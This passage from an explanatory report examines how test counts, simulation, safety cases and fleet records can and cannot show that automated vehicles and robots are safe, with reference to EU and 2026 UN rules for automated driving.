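Here v is the speed at which the vehicles are closing, β is the automated vehicle's full braking of 6 m/s², ρ is the 0.1 seconds it takes to start braking, and τ is the 0.3 seconds it takes to reach full braking. At 60 km/h, or 16.7 m/s, this gives 1.39 + 0.1 + 0.15 = 1.64 seconds. If another vehicle cuts in with less time than that and the automated vehicle hits it, the automated vehicle hasn't broken this requirement. Vehicles with standing passengers brake more gently when another vehicle cuts in, so the limit for them is 3.63 seconds. Like the 1.5 m in the warehouse rule, these limits turn "drive safely" into something a monitor can check.

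Passing the compulsory tests provides little evidence that the failure rate is as low as 10^-7. Even 100 passes in a row would support only the claim that the rate is at most about 3% in situations like those tested. The regulation uses the tests to confirm minimum performance, not as statistical evidence. For untested conditions, the manufacturer has to satisfy the authority in some other way that the vehicle remains under safe control.

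Simulation can be part of that evidence. The manufacturer has to show that simulated results agree with physical tests, and the authority can't base approval on simulation alone or accept it in place of the compulsory physical tests. These rules limit how much harm an inaccurate simulator can do, but a few dozen physical tests can't show that the gap between simulated and real results is small enough for a limit of 10^-7.

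### The UN rules of 2026

In June 2026 the UN forum that sets vehicle standards adopted the first global rules for automated driving systems. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), the main requirements are that manufacturers have an audited system for managing safety, use test environments that meet strict credibility criteria, provide evidence that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk, and monitor it continuously once it is in use. The vehicle must also drive at least as well as a competent human.

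The forum adopted the same requirements under two treaties. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a law firm's summary from shortly before the vote, explains the difference. One version is a UN Regulation, which binds the countries that apply it, such as Japan, South Korea and the members of the EU. The other is a template for countries including the United States, China and Canada, which decide separately whether to put it into national law. NHTSA, the American road-safety agency, says in its *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) that a country that can't adopt the template is expected to notify the forum and explain why.

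UN News expected the rules to enter into force in about a month, but the secretary of the working party that prepared them told AFP the date would be January 2027, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* (2026). Guidance on interpreting the rules was also unfinished at the time of the vote. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) describes a draft that the working party was due to consider in September.

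The rules don't set a number of test runs or miles. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that the draft avoided a single "bright-line" performance measure and relied on a safety case instead. Manufacturers have to test in simulation, on tracks and on roads, and regulators check whether their scenarios cover reasonably foreseeable conditions. Regulators can then run their own tests to confirm the manufacturer's claims. An April 2026 proposal on how to choose these tests, GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), would let regulators simulate some of them if the simulator suits the situation. This gives simulation a larger role than the EU's 2022 text, which requires the authority's minimum tests to be physical, so more depends on how strictly regulators apply the criteria for a simulation's credibility.

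### What a safety case for the warehouse robot could look like

A safety case consists of claims, evidence for them, and arguments that connect the two. Suppose the warehouse developers claim that their robot breaks its rule in at most 1 in 100,000 runs. They could divide this into smaller claims:

| Claim | Evidence | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The main controller fails in at most 1 in 1,000 runs | 2,995 clean physical runs | The developers used some of the runs to adjust the controller |
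| The monitor has at most a 1 in 100 chance of being imperfect | A proof of its code, and a scanner of its own | Another program can ignore its command to brake |
| The tests matched the operating mix | A count of situations over several months | The warehouse changes its shelf layout |
| The brakes work as well as the monitor assumes | Measurements on clean and dusty floors | Someone spills oil |

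The argument is that multiplying the figures in the first two claims gives 1 in 100,000 if the other two claims are true. The assessor has to add up the doubts about all four. Someone who saw only the 2,995 passes could not get from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000.

The table also shows the main weakness of safety cases. One wrong claim can invalidate the whole argument, and the people who write it have an interest in its conclusion. Two careful assessors could disagree about whether 1 in 100 is a fair figure for the monitor. They would have less to disagree about with a count of runs without failure, but as the operating-system example showed, that count can be just as misleading when its conditions don't hold.

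### What a driverless fleet's record can show about deaths

Once vehicles are on the road, the manufacturer can compare their record with that of human drivers. Deaths are so rare that a fleet's record can provide strong evidence about injuries and almost none about deaths. In the American figures that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers have about 77 reported injuries and 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.

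Suppose a driverless fleet covers 100 million miles with 20 reported injuries and no deaths. Its injury rate is 74% lower than the human one, with a 95% interval from 60% to 84%. That is convincing evidence of fewer injuries, if the comparison is fair. But human drivers would have been expected to cause only about one death over that distance, so the fleet's zero could easily be luck:

| Miles without a death | Deaths expected at the human rate | Highest death rate not ruled out, at 95% confidence |
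|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 0.1 | 27 times the human rate |
| 50 million | 0.5 | 5.5 times |
| 100 million | 1.1 | 2.7 times |
| 275 million | 3.0 | the human rate |
| 1 billion | 10.9 | about a quarter of it |

A single death in the 100 million miles would raise the 2.7 to 4.3.

A fleet with 74% fewer injuries may well have fewer deaths too, since many of the same mistakes cause both. But this inference assumes that driverless cars have roughly the same ratio of deaths to injuries as human drivers. A car that avoids nearly all minor collisions but fails to see a stopped truck on a motorway once every 50 million miles would have an excellent injury record and a higher death rate than human drivers.

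The comparison is also fair only if the human figures come from similar driving. The EU defines unreasonable risk relative to human driving in comparable services and situations, and a national average isn't comparable for a fleet that drives only in cities or only in good weather. Differences in reporting can also make a company's cars look worse than they are, because a company that has to report every contact will record small collisions that human drivers settle between themselves. If the company updates the software every few weeks, much of the 100 million miles was driven by versions that are no longer on the road.

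### How many trials robot researchers run

Research on robots that learn their behaviour uses far fewer trials. The earlier examples had between 20 and 60 physical trials each. At 95% confidence, 20 trials without a failure rule out only failure rates above 13.9%, 40 rule out only rates above 7.2%, and 60 rule out only rates above 4.9%.

Most learned controllers don't pass every trial. With one failure in 50, a rate of up to 9.1% remains possible.

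These trial counts are often enough for the researchers' purposes. For example, 50 trials each are enough to easily tell apart two controllers that succeed 30% and 80% of the time. But these trial counts aren't enough to support a safety claim, and the trials usually measure only whether the robot finished its task. The robot that pressed the stove button too hard showed that safety is a separate matter. A buyer who reads that a robot succeeded in 50 out of 50 trials can expect it to probably do the job, but may still know nothing about whether it keeps to its rule near people.

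### How low the risk should be

Everyone knows a fixed numerical limit, such as a SIL or the EU's 10^-7 deaths per hour, in advance. A company can't relax it after seeing disappointing results, and regulators can hold competing designs to the same standard. But a limit low enough to satisfy the public may be impossible to test. People then either use numbers that don't apply or, as with most SIL software, replace the number with a list of good working practices.

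Comparing a machine with a human driver ties the limit to a risk that people already accept, but the limit depends on which driver is chosen. The EU's definition refers to manually driven vehicles, whose record includes drivers who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. The UN rules refer to a competent and careful driver, a stricter standard that is harder to measure because accident statistics don't separate out careful drivers. A vehicle can also be no worse overall yet put pedestrians in more danger than before, if it protects its passengers well enough. The EU regulation partly guards against this by requiring that the vehicle not put the lives of people inside it above those of people outside. The warehouse robot may have no obvious human equivalent, since a person pushing a trolley causes different accidents.

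He, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems*, want developers to prove that the failure rate is below a set limit, and then lower the limit step by step. Embodied AI means AI that controls a physical machine. They consider it impractical to prove such a machine safe in every scenario, and they distrust plain simulated testing because the simulator may understate the risk. Their term "residual risk" means, in the simplest case, the failure probability p.

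They add that when safety depends on how people react to the machine, developers can assume the worst behaviour that is reasonable instead of estimating how often people behave dangerously. In the first operating mix for the warehouse, people stepped out from behind shelves in 5% of trips, and p was about 1 in 19,000. If the developers assume that someone steps out on every trip, p is 1 in 1,000. The limit is 19 times worse, but it no longer depends on the 5% estimate being right.

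As examples of limits, He and colleagues cite 10^-9 failures per flight hour for aircraft and 10^-4 per item for robots that handle objects. Testing to the robot limit is feasible because it takes 29,956 items without a failure, which a robot picking up one every ten seconds would handle in three and a half days. Testing to the aircraft limit would take 3 billion flight hours without a failure. For self-driving cars, they cite a crash rate of 5 × 10^-7 "per population", which half the respondents in a survey found acceptable.

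The proposal rightly requires a stated limit and an argument that the whole system meets it, but the word "provable" overstates what developers can currently show. Any proof about p depends on how often each scenario occurs and how the real machine behaves in it, and developers can rarely measure either precisely enough to support a very low limit.

Treating tests as only one part of a safety case avoids this problem by allowing other evidence, and the UN rules for road vehicles now take this approach. It is the most workable approach for machines whose limits are too low to test, but also the easiest to abuse, because a manufacturer can make up for weak evidence with a long document. A safety case is much easier to check if the manufacturer states a numerical limit and which part of it the tests support. The warehouse developers could say in one sentence that their tests support 1 in 1,000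 and that the remaining factor of 100 comes from their belief in the monitor.
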